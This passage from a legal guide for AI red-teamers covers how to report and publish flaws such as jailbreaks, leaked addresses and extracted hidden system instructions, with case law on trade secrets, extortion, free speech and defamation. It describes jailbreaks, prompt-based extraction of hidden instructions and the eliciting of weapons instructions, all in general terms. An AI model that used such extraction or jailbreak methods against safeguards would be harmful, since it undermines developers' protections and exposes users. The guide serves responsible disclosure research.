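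Chatbots sometimes invent names and addresses, so the two people may not exist. The staff should leave most of the checking to the developer, which can see whether the chatbot drew on a customer database. Contacting the people directly could alarm them, and the company that leaked the data usually has the duty to notify them. If the developer does nothing, Saltmarsh should ask a lawyer how to warn the two people.

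Saltmarsh should delete the original once the developer has reproduced the problem, unless it expects a lawsuit. A court can penalise someone who destroys relevant evidence when litigation is likely, so in that case the staff should keep one encrypted copy, record who has access to it, and ask their lawyer when they can delete it.

### Hidden instructions, parameters and code

The hidden instructions may be a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner can sue someone who acquires a trade secret by "improper means", or who discloses it knowing that it was acquired that way. Improper means include theft, misrepresentation and breaking a duty of secrecy. The Act expressly excludes reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it functions)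 from improper means.

The law firm Troutman (2025) asks whether instructions that a model freely gives out can still be a trade secret. A developer can point out that it trained the model to refuse to reveal them and that competitors would like to read them. A researcher can reply that the instructions are hardly secret if any customer who finds the right wording can get them. The researcher's argument is strongest when the instructions are a few generic lines telling the chatbot to be polite, and weaker when they are pages of detail that took months to develop.

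*OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical* could have settled some of this. OpenEvidence sued Pathway, a Canadian competitor, in a Massachusetts federal court in February 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reported its allegation that Pathway impersonated a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get into a service restricted to medical use. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway then sent dozens of malicious prompts over many months and used what it learned to build a "copycat" platform. It claimed trade secret theft, violations of the CFAA and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, breach of contract and unfair competition.

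Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case in June. According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway argued that it had obtained only public information and that prompting a public chatbot was lawful reverse engineering. OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint in August, and Pathway responded that its rival had not identified any trade secret.

OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025, after Doximity bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law reported that the dismissal was without prejudice, so OpenEvidence could bring the claims again, and that it planned to pursue them in its case against Doximity. The two companies settled that case in October 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report by 何. Neither case produced a ruling on whether extracting hidden instructions by prompting is trade secret theft.

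Saltmarsh is in a better position than Pathway was. Its staff aren't building a competing product, and they used their own accounts, so the developer would struggle to accuse them of misrepresentation.

The contract is the main weakness in a reverse-engineering defence. The terms of service that Saltmarsh's staff accepted probably ban reverse engineering, so the developer could sue for breach even if its trade secret claim failed. The developer could also argue that breaking the contract made the method improper. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* describes this as an open question for customers who extract large amounts of a model's output. The argument seems weaker when only a few prompts were used, because a promise not to reverse engineer a product is different from a promise to keep its contents secret.

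The amount of data collected also affects legal risk. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes from a public insurance website in four days. The federal appeals court that covers Florida held that taking so many could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up an individual quote. A researcher who wants to show that a model's parameters can be recovered should recover a small part and estimate the cost of recovering the rest. Collecting enough to build a working copy would add legal risk without making the report much more useful.

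If a chatbot or a badly configured server reveals source code or a file of model parameters, the researcher should note the file's name and location and stop. Downloading the whole file makes it easier to bring trade secret and CFAA claims against the researcher. A chatbot's hidden instructions sometimes contain passwords or access keys. The researcher should report that a key was visible and mask most of it, but never try it, because using it would mean entering another system without permission.

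Sending the developer the full text reveals nothing it doesn't already know. Sending it to a competitor or a public database could destroy the secrecy that gives the text its value, and greatly increase the damages the developer could claim. Saltmarsh should give anyone other than the developer a description instead, such as "the model disclosed about 600 words of its hidden instructions".

Federal law also protects some confidential disclosures to government officials or a lawyer, if they are made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the chatbot's instructions were to lie to customers about refunds, Saltmarsh could show those instructions in confidence to a consumer-protection agency without liability under trade secret law. The protection doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or the general public.

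### Instructions for making weapons

A jailbreak report may contain instructions for making a bomb or a poison, because testers often request such instructions to show that a safeguard has failed. The main federal ban, section 842(p) of Title 18, covers teaching people how to make or use explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, including chemical and biological weapons. It also covers distributing information about how to make or use them, and carries up to 20 years in prison.

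Unlike the law on CSAM, this ban depends on what the person intends or knows about the use of the information. A person commits the offence in either of these ways:

- by teaching or distributing the information with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence;
- by giving it to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

A researcher who sends a transcript to the developer's safety team does neither. Knowing that a criminal might someday read a report is also different from knowing that a particular recipient plans an attack. But a researcher who shared the transcript in an online group after a member talked about bombing a building could be in serious legal trouble.

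Information about nuclear weapons needs extra care because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design more broadly. A person can commit an offence by communicating it with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or benefit a foreign country. The government has argued that the restriction applies even to information that private citizens worked out for themselves. A tester shouldn't ask a model for nuclear weapon designs without specialist legal advice. Sending technical details about any weapon to someone abroad may also raise export control questions.

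A jailbreak report rarely needs to include usable instructions for causing harm. To show that its method works, Saltmarsh can use a request that the models normally refuse but whose answer is harmless, such as one for a string of crude insults aimed at a fictional character. If it needs to show that the safeguards fail on weapons specifically, the staff should stop as soon as the model begins to give useful technical help. They can keep the prompt and the opening of the answer, but remove quantities, ingredients and procedural steps.

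The staff should not try to find out whether the instructions would work. Mixing the chemicals could be dangerous and a crime in itself, and asking the model to correct its mistakes would improve the recipe. Saltmarsh can tell the developer that it has not checked the answer and ask for an expert on the safety team to assess it. If the transcript already contains complete instructions, the staff should keep it offline and encrypted until the developer has confirmed the problem, then delete the technical parts unless their lawyer tells them to preserve the evidence.

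## Choose the recipient, the timing and the amount of detail

The developer is usually the best first recipient because it can fix the model. Its safe harbour, if it has one, also normally covers only researchers who report to it first. When several companies share a flaw, a coordinator can reach them all, but the researcher gives up control over the timing. Publishing immediately reaches the most people, but the researcher loses the most legal protection.

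Saltmarsh can send different findings to different recipients. The leaked addresses and the hidden instructions each concern one developer, and Saltmarsh should report each only to that developer. The jailbreak affects four companies, so it is worth reporting to a coordinator as well.

### The routes compared

The anonymity entries for named systems come from the FLARE-AI survey by Longpre and colleagues, who looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026.

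| Route | Legal protection gained or lost | Confidentiality | Anonymity | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's bounty or inbox | Safe harbour, if the company offers one that covers the finding | Often required until the company agrees to publication | Anthropic's form allows it; Google's and OpenAI's do not | Usually one company |
| Coordinator | No immunity, but good evidence of responsible conduct | Until the coordinator publishes | CERT/CC allows it | All the developers it contacts, then the public |
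| Flaw or incident database | None; early publication may forfeit a developer's safe harbour | Little, since most entries become public | The AI Incident Database allows it; AVID and AIAAIC do not | Researchers and the public, but perhaps not the developer |
| Regulator | Trade secret law protects some confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking | Usually good, subject to public-records laws | Depends on the agency | One agency, which may have power to order changes |
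| Peer-reviewed paper | None of its own, though a university may give legal and ethical advice | Reviewers see the draft | Usually only during review | Specialists, often months later |
| Immediate publication | Usually forfeits safe harbour; free-speech law may protect the words but not the testing | None | A pseudonym, which may not last | Everyone, including attackers |

Anonymity is weaker for AI testing than the table suggests, because most AI testing happens on the developer's own servers. The developer can search its logs for an unusual prompt and find the account that sent it. Anonymous reporters may also struggle to prove later that they followed the company's policy.

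According to CERT/CC's *For Reporters*, people who report without an account cannot take part in the coordination, because they cannot open the case file. But reporters can instead give CERT/CC their name and ask it not to pass the name on. *General Policy Questions* lists a reporter's wish for anonymity among the reasons CERT/CC may take a case, along with a flaw that affects several vendors.

A database is a poor place to report a working jailbreak first. Longpre and colleagues found that AVID, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database can all make reports public, but found no process at any of them for coordinating with affected developers. A researcher could accidentally publish an attack before any company had heard of it.

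### What the FLARE-AI survey found

The survey covered 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight shared reports or coordinated with other organisations. OpenAI's bounty form had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a project that catalogues attacks on AI, had 53.

Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know which reporting channels existed. People submitting reports wanted short forms, but recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem.

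Recipients also said they need to know whether a reporter has published the flaw or is about to, so that they can set priorities. Only CERT/CC and Google asked about this on their forms. Saltmarsh should share its publication plans even when a form doesn't ask for them, since a developer that learns about publication from the news is more likely to call its lawyers.

### A standard report and a single form

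FLARE-AI builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors from AI, security, law and other fields. As Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise its argument in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when similar systems have the same weakness.

One of the three parts of the paper's remedy is a standard flaw report, in which researchers would give the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For a bad output, they would also report how often it appears, since a jailbreak that worked in 45 of 50 attempts needs a different response from one that worked once.

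Developers would accept reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws, let reporters stay anonymous while discussing a fix, and offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action without evidence that the researcher broke the company's testing rules. This promise would be much better for researchers than Anthropic's "sole determination" clause.

A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who could help, from the supplier of the training data to the maker of an app built on the model. It would also set publication delays for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time.

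FLARE-AI provides a form and routes reports, but it doesn't negotiate deadlines as the centre does. Reporters start by answering the CSAM screening question described earlier and stating whether harm has already happened and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. Further questions depend on these answers. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

The software then suggests recipients based on the product and the type of flaw. The reporter can download the report without sending it, or choose from dozens of developers, agencies, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI sends the report to the chosen recipients by email or a direct software connection and doesn't keep a central copy. Saltmarsh could notify four developers and CERT/CC in one step.

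A research team should consider each company carefully before selecting it as a recipient, because sending one report to four companies means admitting the testing to four legal departments, each with its own policy.

The field about policy violations can expose the reporter to legal risk. The sample report in the FLARE-AI paper describes a model extraction attack and adds that it potentially violates terms of service on reverse engineering. A researcher who wrote that about their own test would give the developer evidence for a contract claim. Longpre and colleagues changed the field's label to "Potential policy violations" after someone pointed out that the original wording implied wrongdoing by the reporter. The safest entry names the rule that the *model's answer* broke, such as a ban on giving users dangerous medical advice.

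Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a reporting tool such as FLARE-AI does not resolve difficult questions about researchers' liability and safe harbours. They also haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The tool saves a researcher a lot of typing, but the legal position is the same as if the researcher had sent separate emails.

### Which findings call for advance notice

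Transluce, a US non-profit that evaluates AI systems, does not give developers advance notice of every finding. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) divides flaws into two groups.

Transluce's policy defines a *security vulnerability* as a reproducible flaw that people widely agree is undesirable, that could meaningfully help malicious users cause near-term harm, and that has a specific, feasible fix. Transluce generally tells the developer about such a flaw first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix it. If the flaw may affect other systems, Transluce may warn their developers too.

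AI testers mostly find *behavioural flaws*, including flattery, deception, hate speech and bad responses to people in distress. Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would make the public safer. If a chatbot encourages teenagers to starve themselves, parents benefit from knowing now, and publication helps attackers very little.

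This distinction is sensible, but jailbreaks don't fit it neatly. Transluce counts "universal jailbreaks" as security vulnerabilities, even though its definition requires a specific fix and many jailbreaks don't have one. Saltmarsh should still treat its jailbreak as a security vulnerability, because it works on four companies' models, a criminal could use it, and each company can probably block this particular version.

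Transluce may also skip advance notice if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has retaliated against researchers before. That gives companies a reason to adopt safe harbours. Copying this policy would be risky for a group with no lawyer, because the group would be publishing without warning about the companies that have promised researchers the least legal protection. A small group would do better to contact such a company through CERT/CC.

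The policy implements part of AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include Transluce, METR and RAND. Requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the standard as minimum conditions for a credible outside evaluation: enough access to the model, enough computing power and time, evaluators' control over their methods and how they present their results, and openness about how they worked.

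The European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). AEF-1 doesn't bind developers or courts, but it can help a researcher legally in an indirect way. Someone who published a disclosure policy before finding a flaw, and then followed it, can more easily show that they didn't pick a deadline to punish a particular company.

### How long to wait

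No law sets how long a private researcher must give a developer to fix a flaw before publishing it. Customary periods vary a lot, and most come from organisations that report ordinary software flaws.

| Who sets the deadline | Normal time before publication | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws | 90 days | 7 days |
| CIRCL, a coordinator in Luxembourg | 60 days to supply a fix, with extensions by agreement | Not a fixed period |
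| Transluce | Generally no more than 60 days | Not a fixed period |
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a fix | May publish earlier |
| Anthropic, for reports it sends before 2027 | 90 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic, for reports it sends from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 7 days |
| OpenAI, for flaws it finds in other companies' software | No fixed period | May publish without consent |

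Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a company releases a fix within 90 days, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix. CIRCL's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy* requires a company that needs more time to explain why and propose a new date. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) keeps reports private by default, with exceptions for companies that don't respond or don't act.

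On 16 November 2026, Anthropic announced its shorter deadlines, which apply to flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the 90-day wait was based on the assumption that fixes moved at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug. AI now helps write the fixes, and Anthropic is seeing more bugs that others have also found. The company will also aim to call in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30.

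The rediscovery argument is convincing, but a short deadline doesn't guarantee a quick repair. Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard listed 5,087 flaws reported to open-source projects by 2 November 2026. Anthropic knew of fixes for 629 of them, about 12 percent, although some of the reports may have been recent. Anthropic allows for slow repairs by offering a 14-day extension to maintainers who are making progress, and more time for flaws that are unusually hard to repair.

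None of this limits how long Anthropic can take to address a flaw in its own products. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* refers outside researchers to the separate policy described earlier. So Anthropic will give a volunteer maintainer 30 days to deal with a serious bug but sets itself no deadline for letting researchers publish. A researcher negotiating a publication date with Anthropic could reasonably point out this difference.

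For Saltmarsh's jailbreak, 45 days from the first notice is a good starting point. It matches CERT/CC's normal practice, so a developer would struggle to call the date reckless. Saltmarsh can agree to wait longer if a company describes what it is doing and names a date.

CERT/CC's deadline may conflict with a developer's secrecy condition. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* provides for publication whether or not a fix exists, and anyone who submits a report gives CERT/CC the final decision on coordination and on what it publishes. A developer could then argue that Saltmarsh broke the developer's safe harbour conditions by starting a process that Saltmarsh couldn't stop. Before submitting anything, Saltmarsh should ask each developer whether it objects to CERT/CC's involvement. If one does, Saltmarsh's staff have to choose between that developer's safe harbour and a firm publication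 date.

Google Project Zero has been trying partial disclosure. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would name the company and product and give the date when the 90 days expire, but withhold technical details. Outsiders can then see whether a company is slow. Saltmarsh shouldn't do this with a developer whose policy, like Anthropic's, also forbids revealing that a vulnerability exists.

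### How much detail to give

The developer needs enough detail to reproduce the flaw, which for a jailbreak normally means the exact prompt. CERT/CC needs the prompt too, along with a list of the affected companies. A database entry can wait until after the fix or the deadline, and it can describe the general method without a working example.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends being as transparent as possible by default and, where feasible, sharing enough information for others to repeat the evaluation. This is good advice for explaining how a test worked and how often it succeeded, but it is bad advice to follow immediately for an attack that still works. Transluce may hold back some attack prompts even after publication, partly to check later whether the developer fixed the wider problem or only blocked the examples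 in the report.

Each of the four developers should get the results for its own model. Saltmarsh can tell each one that the jailbreak also works on other companies' models, without ranking the companies or sharing transcripts from the other models. It should also assume that the developer will share the report with others. For example, Anthropic's bounty rules on HackerOne give the company full rights to use a report and to share details with third parties to fix the problem.

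### When a request becomes extortion

Asking for money in exchange for silence about a flaw can be a crime, even if the research was lawful. Federal law makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to send an interstate message that threatens someone's property or reputation with intent to extort money or anything else of value. This applies even if the flaw is real. In *United States v. Jackson* (1999), a federal appeals court in New York held that a threat to someone's reputation is wrongful if the person making it has no plausible claim to the money.

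The CFAA has an extortion offence, with a maximum of five years in prison for a first conviction. It covers threats to damage a computer and threats to reveal information obtained from it without authorisation. A demand over the hidden instructions or the leaked addresses could fall under it if a court found that Saltmarsh had exceeded its authorised access. The Justice Department's charging policy for good-faith research would not cover such a demand, because it expressly excludes people who look for flaws to extort the owners.

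Demanding money can be extortion even if the payment is called a bounty. In 2016 two hackers downloaded data on 57 million Uber users and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, and both later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit extortion.

Applying for a published reward through the company's own form is fine, and so is stating a plain deadline, such as "we plan to publish on 1 March; please tell us if you need longer". The danger is in linking the two, for instance by writing that Saltmarsh would "consider" delaying publication if the company hired it as a consultant. A request for a promise not to sue also belongs in a separate letter from the publication date, because the company's lawyers could call that promise a thing of value.

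If a company without a bounty programme offers money unprompted, Saltmarsh should have a lawyer read the terms before replying, because the company may be trying to buy silence.

### A checklist for the report

State these things:

- the product, model and version, and whether the test used the website, an app or an API;
- the date, time zone, country and conversation ID;
- what the model did, what it should have done, and who could be hurt;
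- the steps to reproduce the flaw, with the number of attempts and successes;
- when testing stopped, who else has the report, and when publication is planned.

Leave these out:

- illegal images, real personal data, working passwords and usable weapons instructions;
- other companies' transcripts or confidential material;
- opinions about whether the testing broke a contract or a law;
- accusations about the developer's motives, and guesses presented as findings.

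Never ask for these in return for silence, delay, deletion or further details:

- money, including a "bounty" that the company hasn't advertised;
- a job, a consulting contract, free credits or a donation.

Keep these records:

- the report as sent, the receipt, and a list of who received which version;
- dated copies of the terms and disclosure policies in force during the testing and on the day of the report;
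- a log of the accounts, prompts and dates, with personal data removed;
- every reply, notes of phone calls, and written confirmation of any permission or extension.

Five years is a reasonable minimum for keeping them, because that is the usual time limit for bringing federal criminal charges.

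## Publish without creating a new claim

In the US, the First Amendment's free-speech clause strongly protects a paper that truthfully describes a flaw in an AI system. It gives less protection to working attack code and very little to the testing behind the paper. A company that can't dispute a paper's findings may therefore sue over how the researchers got them.

Saltmarsh can publish its jailbreak at fairly low risk once the notice period ends, provided it describes the method in general terms and reports exactly what it observed. It should leave out the two addresses and the text of the hidden instructions.

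### What free-speech law protects

The First Amendment restricts the government, including judges, who use government power when they forbid a publication or award damages for one. It does not stop a developer from closing a researcher's account.

Courts are especially reluctant to forbid speech before it happens (a *prior restraint*). In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War, even though their source had leaked it.

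Free-speech law protects people much less if they broke the law to get the information. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a radio host broadcast a phone call that a stranger had recorded illegally. The Supreme Court held that the host was not liable, because the call concerned a public issue and the host had played no part in the recording. The person who made the recording could not have used that defence. Saltmarsh is writing about its own tests, so a journalist who reports the findings would be safer than Saltmarsh.

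The First Amendment doesn't release people from their promises. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a source seek damages from newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then printed his name. A researcher who signs a non-disclosure agreement and publishes anyway is in much the same position as the newspapers.

### MBTA v. Anderson

In 2008 three MIT students found they could forge magnetic-stripe tickets for Boston's subway. They planned to explain this on 10 August at DEFCON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. They began their advertisement with "Want free subway rides for life?" and promised to release several software tools, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014).

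The students had been fairly careful. On 4 August they met an FBI agent and a detective from the MBTA, the transit authority, and agreed to write a summary of the flaws. They also left out of their talk how to calculate the checksum, a number used to detect altered tickets. Their lawyer told the court that nobody could forge a working ticket without it. The students thought they had settled the MBTA's concerns, but the MBTA sued them and MIT on 8 August.

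Judge Douglas Woodlock held a hearing the next day, a Saturday, with the students listening by phone. He ordered them not to provide any "program, information, software code, or command" that would materially help someone attack the fare system. He said he wasn't banning all discussion at the conference, but because the order covered "information," the students could present little of their talk.

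The order relied on the CFAA's damage provision. Woodlock reasoned that giving the talk would count as transmitting information and lost fares as damage. According to *MBTA v. Anderson, Transcript from Hearing on Aug. 9, 2008* (2008), he also said that if a listener forged tickets, the students would be "aiders and abettors". He kept returning to the advertisement, which he read as an offer to help people commit a crime. The missing checksum didn't persuade him, because he thought even incremental information could help a criminal.

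Judge George O'Toole took over the case and lifted the order on 19 August. He adopted the narrow reading of the damage provision described earlier, that it covers technical transmissions to a computer and probably not a talk to an audience. He also doubted that the MBTA could show the required $5,000 loss, since nobody knew whether the talk would lead anyone to forge tickets. The MBTA dropped its claims against the students in October and later worked with them to improve the system.

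O'Toole's ruling helps researchers, but it isn't a free-speech precedent. He expressly said he was deciding the matter without reference to the First Amendment, and he gave his reasons aloud at a preliminary hearing. The students won nine days after they were due to give their talk. During the case, the MBTA had put their slides in a public court file.

A company can therefore stop a conference talk with an order that lasts only a few days. Saltmarsh should find a lawyer before it announces a date, and give the talk a dull title. Woodlock also complained that the MBTA had not received enough information or time to protect itself. If Saltmarsh has given each developer a full report and 45 days, a judge is less likely to have the same complaint.

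### When code counts as speech

Three cases about encryption mark the point where protection starts to weaken.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government required an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that the program's source code was protected speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place, so the decision isn't binding.

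In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the federal appeals court that covers Ohio also held that source code is speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said judges should consider what code can do when deciding whether the government may regulate it.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. The federal appeals court in New York agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting or linking to it. The order targeted what the program did when run, and the court thought the government had more freedom to restrict that than to restrict ideas.

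The magazine in *Corley* lost because it posted DeCSS, and Section 1201 bans tools for breaking copy protection. No general federal law bans tools for jailbreaking AI models, and the Copyright Office doubts that jailbreak prompts break digital locks. Publishing a jailbreak script is therefore less risky today than posting DeCSS was, but *Corley* suggests that Congress could restrict such scripts without banning papers about them.

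A jailbreak prompt is hard to classify because it is ordinary text that a reader can learn from, but anyone can also paste it into a chatbot and get the result at once. A prompt that a paper quotes to explain why a safeguard failed seems closer to the code in *Junger*. A file of 500 tested prompts, with a script that tries them in turn until one works, looks more like DeCSS.

Trade secret law can also limit what a researcher publishes. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a court order against publishing a trade secret can be consistent with the First Amendment. A lower court later reversed the order because the secret had already spread across the internet. Free-speech law may not protect Saltmarsh if it is the first to publish a developer's hidden instructions.

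| What Saltmarsh might publish | Free-speech protection | A safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| The general method and how often it worked | Strong | Add the dates and model versions |
| The exact prompt | Good, but less certain while it still works | Wait for a fix or the deadline |
| A script that runs the attack | Weaker, because it is functional | Publish only the part that scores the models' answers |
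| The full hidden instructions | Weak if they are a trade secret | Describe their length and subject |
| The two people's addresses | Weak, because readers gain nothing from them | Leave them out |

### X Corp. v. CCDH

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a non-profit that studies harmful content online. In February 2023 it reported that ten accounts Twitter had reinstated would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising. It collected the accounts' posts with a tool that copies data from websites automatically, a practice called scraping, which Twitter's terms prohibited.

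Twitter, by then renamed X, sued CCDH in July 2023. It claimed that CCDH had breached its contract with X, violated the CFAA and interfered with X's contract with Brandwatch, a data company whose service CCDH had used through another organisation's login. X sought at least tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. It did not claim defamation, which would have required it to allege that CCDH had published something false.

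In March 2024, Judge Breyer dismissed all of *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*, writing that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X's lawyers had conceded that they alleged no damages that X would have suffered if CCDH had scraped the posts without publishing anything about them. Advertisers left because of what CCDH published, and Breyer would not let X recover the resulting loss through a contract claim. He added that CCDH could not have foreseen such losses when it accepted the platform's terms in 2019.

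Breyer refused to let X rewrite its complaint to claim the cost of staff time spent responding to the scraping. CCDH had used Twitter's own search tool to collect 9,615 public posts, and he didn't believe that responding to this would require dozens of hours of security work. The CFAA claim failed partly because X's investigation costs did not come from any technological harm.

This is the most useful recent decision for someone who breaks a developer's terms and then publishes an embarrassing result, although it isn't settled law. Law professor Eric Goldman supports the outcome, but in his blog post *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech*, he questions the reasoning on foreseeability and calls the ruling "a one-off" that another judge might not follow on different facts.

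The facts could easily be different in a case about AI testing. A person who opens a chatbot account to publish the chatbot's failures can foresee some bad press, and Anthropic's terms mention reputational harm. A developer may also have engineering costs after a jailbreak, whereas X had little to repair. A developer that asks only for an order to stop the testing doesn't need to prove that it lost advertisers.

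X appealed, arguing that its claims were about "data security", not speech, according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that at the Ninth Circuit hearing, one judge questioned the contract damages and another doubted that non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. There seems to be no ruling yet. A published decision for CCDH would bind federal trial courts in California and eight other western states.

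In September 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit by CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, to stop the Trump administration from detaining and deporting him over his work on online safety, Sarah K (2026) reported for CCDH in *We will not be silenced*. A researcher who isn't a US citizen should consider getting immigration advice before publishing on a politically sensitive subject.

### Anti-SLAPP laws

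A SLAPP, short for "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a weak lawsuit meant to silence someone by making them pay for lawyers. Most states have laws that let defendants end such suits early. Breyer used California's, which has two steps:

- The defendant shows that the claim arises from speech, or conduct that furthers speech, on a public issue.
- The company then has to show a reasonable probability of winning. If it can't, the court strikes out the claim.

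Breyer counted CCDH's data collection as part of its speech at the first step, even if CCDH had collected the data improperly. A California court could treat testing a chatbot for a public report the same way. That wouldn't excuse a breach of contract, but the developer would have to show early in the case that its claim had merit.

In California, a defendant who wins this motion can normally recover legal fees from the developer. This may be the most important part of the law for a group with four staff, because a lawyer may take the case expecting the developer to pay.

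Anti-SLAPP laws have gaps. California's doesn't apply to federal claims, so X's CFAA claim had to be challenged in a separate motion. Some federal appeals courts won't apply state anti-SLAPP procedures, and there is no federal anti-SLAPP law. California's law also excludes some statements that businesses make about their competitors' products to win customers, so a company that sells AI security tools may get less protection than Saltmarsh.

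Where a case is heard can therefore determine how much it costs. Media Matters, another non-profit that criticised X, had a contractual right to have X's suits heard in San Francisco. It didn't invoke that right until X had pursued defamation claims in several places for 15 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters’ Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025). *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (Varona, 2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit found Media Matters had waited too long, and in December 2025 lifted an order that had blocked X's case in Ireland. A researcher sued by a developer should immediately ask a lawyer whether the terms of service specify where disputes must be heard.

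### Defamation and product disparagement

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Both people and companies can sue for it. A company that counts as a public figure must also prove *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. Courts often treat large, well-known companies as public figures, but not automatically. A company that isn't a public figure may only have to show that the publisher was careless.

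Product disparagement covers false statements about the quality of a product. It is usually harder to prove, because the company must also show a specific financial loss, such as a customer who cancelled.

*Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984) is reassuring for testers. A magazine's review of a loudspeaker said that the sound of instruments tended to wander "about the room". The trial judge found that the sound had moved along the wall between the speakers, and that the magazine had knowingly published a falsehood. The Supreme Court ruled for the magazine because a poor choice of words to describe a real test is not actual malice.

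AI researchers can make a false statement by accident more easily than loudspeaker reviewers can, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time and its developer may change it the following week. "This chatbot helps users write phishing emails" could be false by the time anyone reads it, whereas "On 3 May, version 2.1 wrote a phishing email in 45 of 50 attempts" stays true after the developer fixes the flaw.

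Saltmarsh should be particularly careful in describing the addresses, because it doesn't know whether they belong to real people. It can accurately write that "the chatbot returned what appeared to be two people's names and home addresses", but "the chatbot leaked customer data" may be wrong. It should also avoid guessing at what the developer knew. If its email went unanswered, giving the date of the email and saying that no reply had arrived by publication is safer than writing "the company ignored our report".

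The staff can give opinions if they also give the facts behind them. A reader who sees the test results can judge whether "inadequate" is a fair description of the safeguard. Sending the developer a draft and correcting any errors it finds would also make carelessness harder to prove.

### Helping someone else commit a crime

If a criminal reads Saltmarsh's paper and uses the jailbreak for fraud, that alone doesn't make Saltmarsh an accomplice. Under federal criminal law, an accomplice must do something to help the crime and must intend it to happen.

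The Supreme Court set a similarly demanding test for civil cases in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law. They argued the companies knew the group used their platforms and did too little to stop it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that a defendant must have consciously and culpably taken part in the wrongdoing to help it succeed, and that knowing generally that some users are terrorists was not enough.

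In *Taamneh*, the Court interpreted one statute but relied on general principles of accomplice liability, so the case is useful well beyond terrorism. Woodlock's remark in the subway case is hard to defend after *Taamneh*. The students knew that a listener might misuse the talk, but they showed little sign of wanting anyone to do so.

The exception is a publisher who wants readers to commit crimes. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a killer followed a book of instructions for contract murder. The publisher conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not block the victims' families from suing, and the publisher later settled.

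Saltmarsh's biggest risk probably comes after publication. If a stranger wrote, "I'm trying to get this working on my bank's chatbot so I can empty some accounts," the staff would know about a specific plan, and debugging the prompt would directly help the stranger carry it out. They should not reply with technical advice. Selling the prompt privately to someone who won't say what it is for would also be a bad idea.

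### Harm done by readers

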